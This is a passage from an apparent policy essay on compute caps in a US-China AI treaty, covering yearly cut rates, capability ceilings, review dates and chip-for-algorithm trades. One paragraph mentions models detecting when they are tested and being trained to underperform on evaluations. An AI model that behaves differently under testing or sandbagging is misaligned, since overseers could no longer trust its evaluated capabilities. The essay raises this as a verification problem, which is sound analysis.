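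The two governments could write a yearly cut into the treaty to avoid renegotiating it, but they might choose the wrong rate. Suppose the treaty assumes threefold growth a year and the true figure is tenfold. After two years, the largest permitted run would have 11 times as much effective compute as at the start. If the true figure were twofold, the run would have less than half as much as at the start, and developers in both countries would complain that the cap was tightening for no reason. Published estimates of the rate differ by even more than this, so a mistake is quite likely.

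Plan A's ceiling applies to what a model can do, whether its developer got there with more chips, better methods or better data. Testing capabilities directly would remove much of the argument about which uncapped input matters most. But the ceiling wouldn't limit how many copies of a permitted model each country runs. With seven times as many chips, the United States could run about seven times as many copies, which matters a great deal if the copies do research or military work.

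Tests are also too unreliable to be the only basis for a treaty. Scher notes that evaluators can't establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A developer might also train a model to do badly on tests, or keep it secret so that it is never tested. Scher would treat an unexpectedly high score as a reason to investigate, and such scores could also help decide when to lower a compute limit.

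Review dates would limit the harm from a bad guess. In the earlier example with equal caps, the range of possible results was much narrower after one year than after three, so each side would risk less with a yearly review.

Frequent reviews also give the losing side more chances to leave. If the cap lapses unless both governments renew it, each has a reason to stockpile chips before every review. If it continues unless both agree to change it, the side that benefits from a mistake can block its correction. It might be better to keep the cap in place during a review and let the governments change only the yearly cut.

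### Trading compute for something else

Negotiators could also accept an unequal ratio and compensate the weaker side, much as Japan accepted 60% of American battleship tonnage in return for limits on Pacific bases. The formula for effective compute gives a rough exchange rate. In the balance sheet, the American lead in algorithms was worth a factor of 1.7, so Washington could offer Beijing either of two deals:

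- 7 to 1 in chips, with both countries publishing all their methods
- 4 to 1 in chips, with both countries keeping their methods secret

Both deals start with an American lead of about 7 to 1 in effective compute, which would stay the same under the first deal. Under the second, it would grow to about 12 to 1 within a year if the countries have equally many researchers and σ is 1, because four times the chips would then let the United States do twice as much research. Beijing would probably find the second deal's 4 to 1 chip ratio easier to defend at home, but it should prefer the first deal, with its published methods, unless its researchers were much more productive than American ones.

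Beijing would also have to trust that American companies had shared all their methods, since a company could publish a hundred useful ones and keep the best. A government that accepts a worse chip ratio in return for algorithms gives up chips, which inspectors can count, for disclosures whose completeness it mostly can't check. Joint research data centres like those in Plan A would reduce this problem but would require much more intrusive inspection.

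Permits offer another kind of trade. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* mentions several cap-and-trade schemes, in which a government limits the total and lets participants buy and sell shares of it. It says limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up this way. A compute permit can specify a number of FLOP, but ideas have no comparable unit.

### Why data, migration and electricity usually stay free

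Some proposals include limits on data. Scher suggests restricting AI-generated training data, or capping computer code at 5% of a new model's training data so that the model would be worse at AI research. Such rules are hard to define and check. A developer can improve a dataset by removing bad examples, which leaves nothing obvious for an inspector to find. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model, but these aren't ready for use in a treaty.

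A limit on migration would restrict people's lives but do little to stop their knowledge from spreading. A researcher who can't move to Beijing can still publish a paper or send a message there. Governments also have little reason to bargain over migration when they can act alone, as China does with exit controls and the United States with visa rules. The closest thing to a migration limit is the AI Futures Project's most secretive option, which would confine researchers to a secure site, and the planners still expect 14% of new methods to leak.

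A strict cap on chips makes a separate limit on electricity unnecessary, because extra power would sit idle without more chips to use it. Limiting a country's whole electricity supply would hurt homes and factories, and limiting only the supply to data centres would favour the United States.
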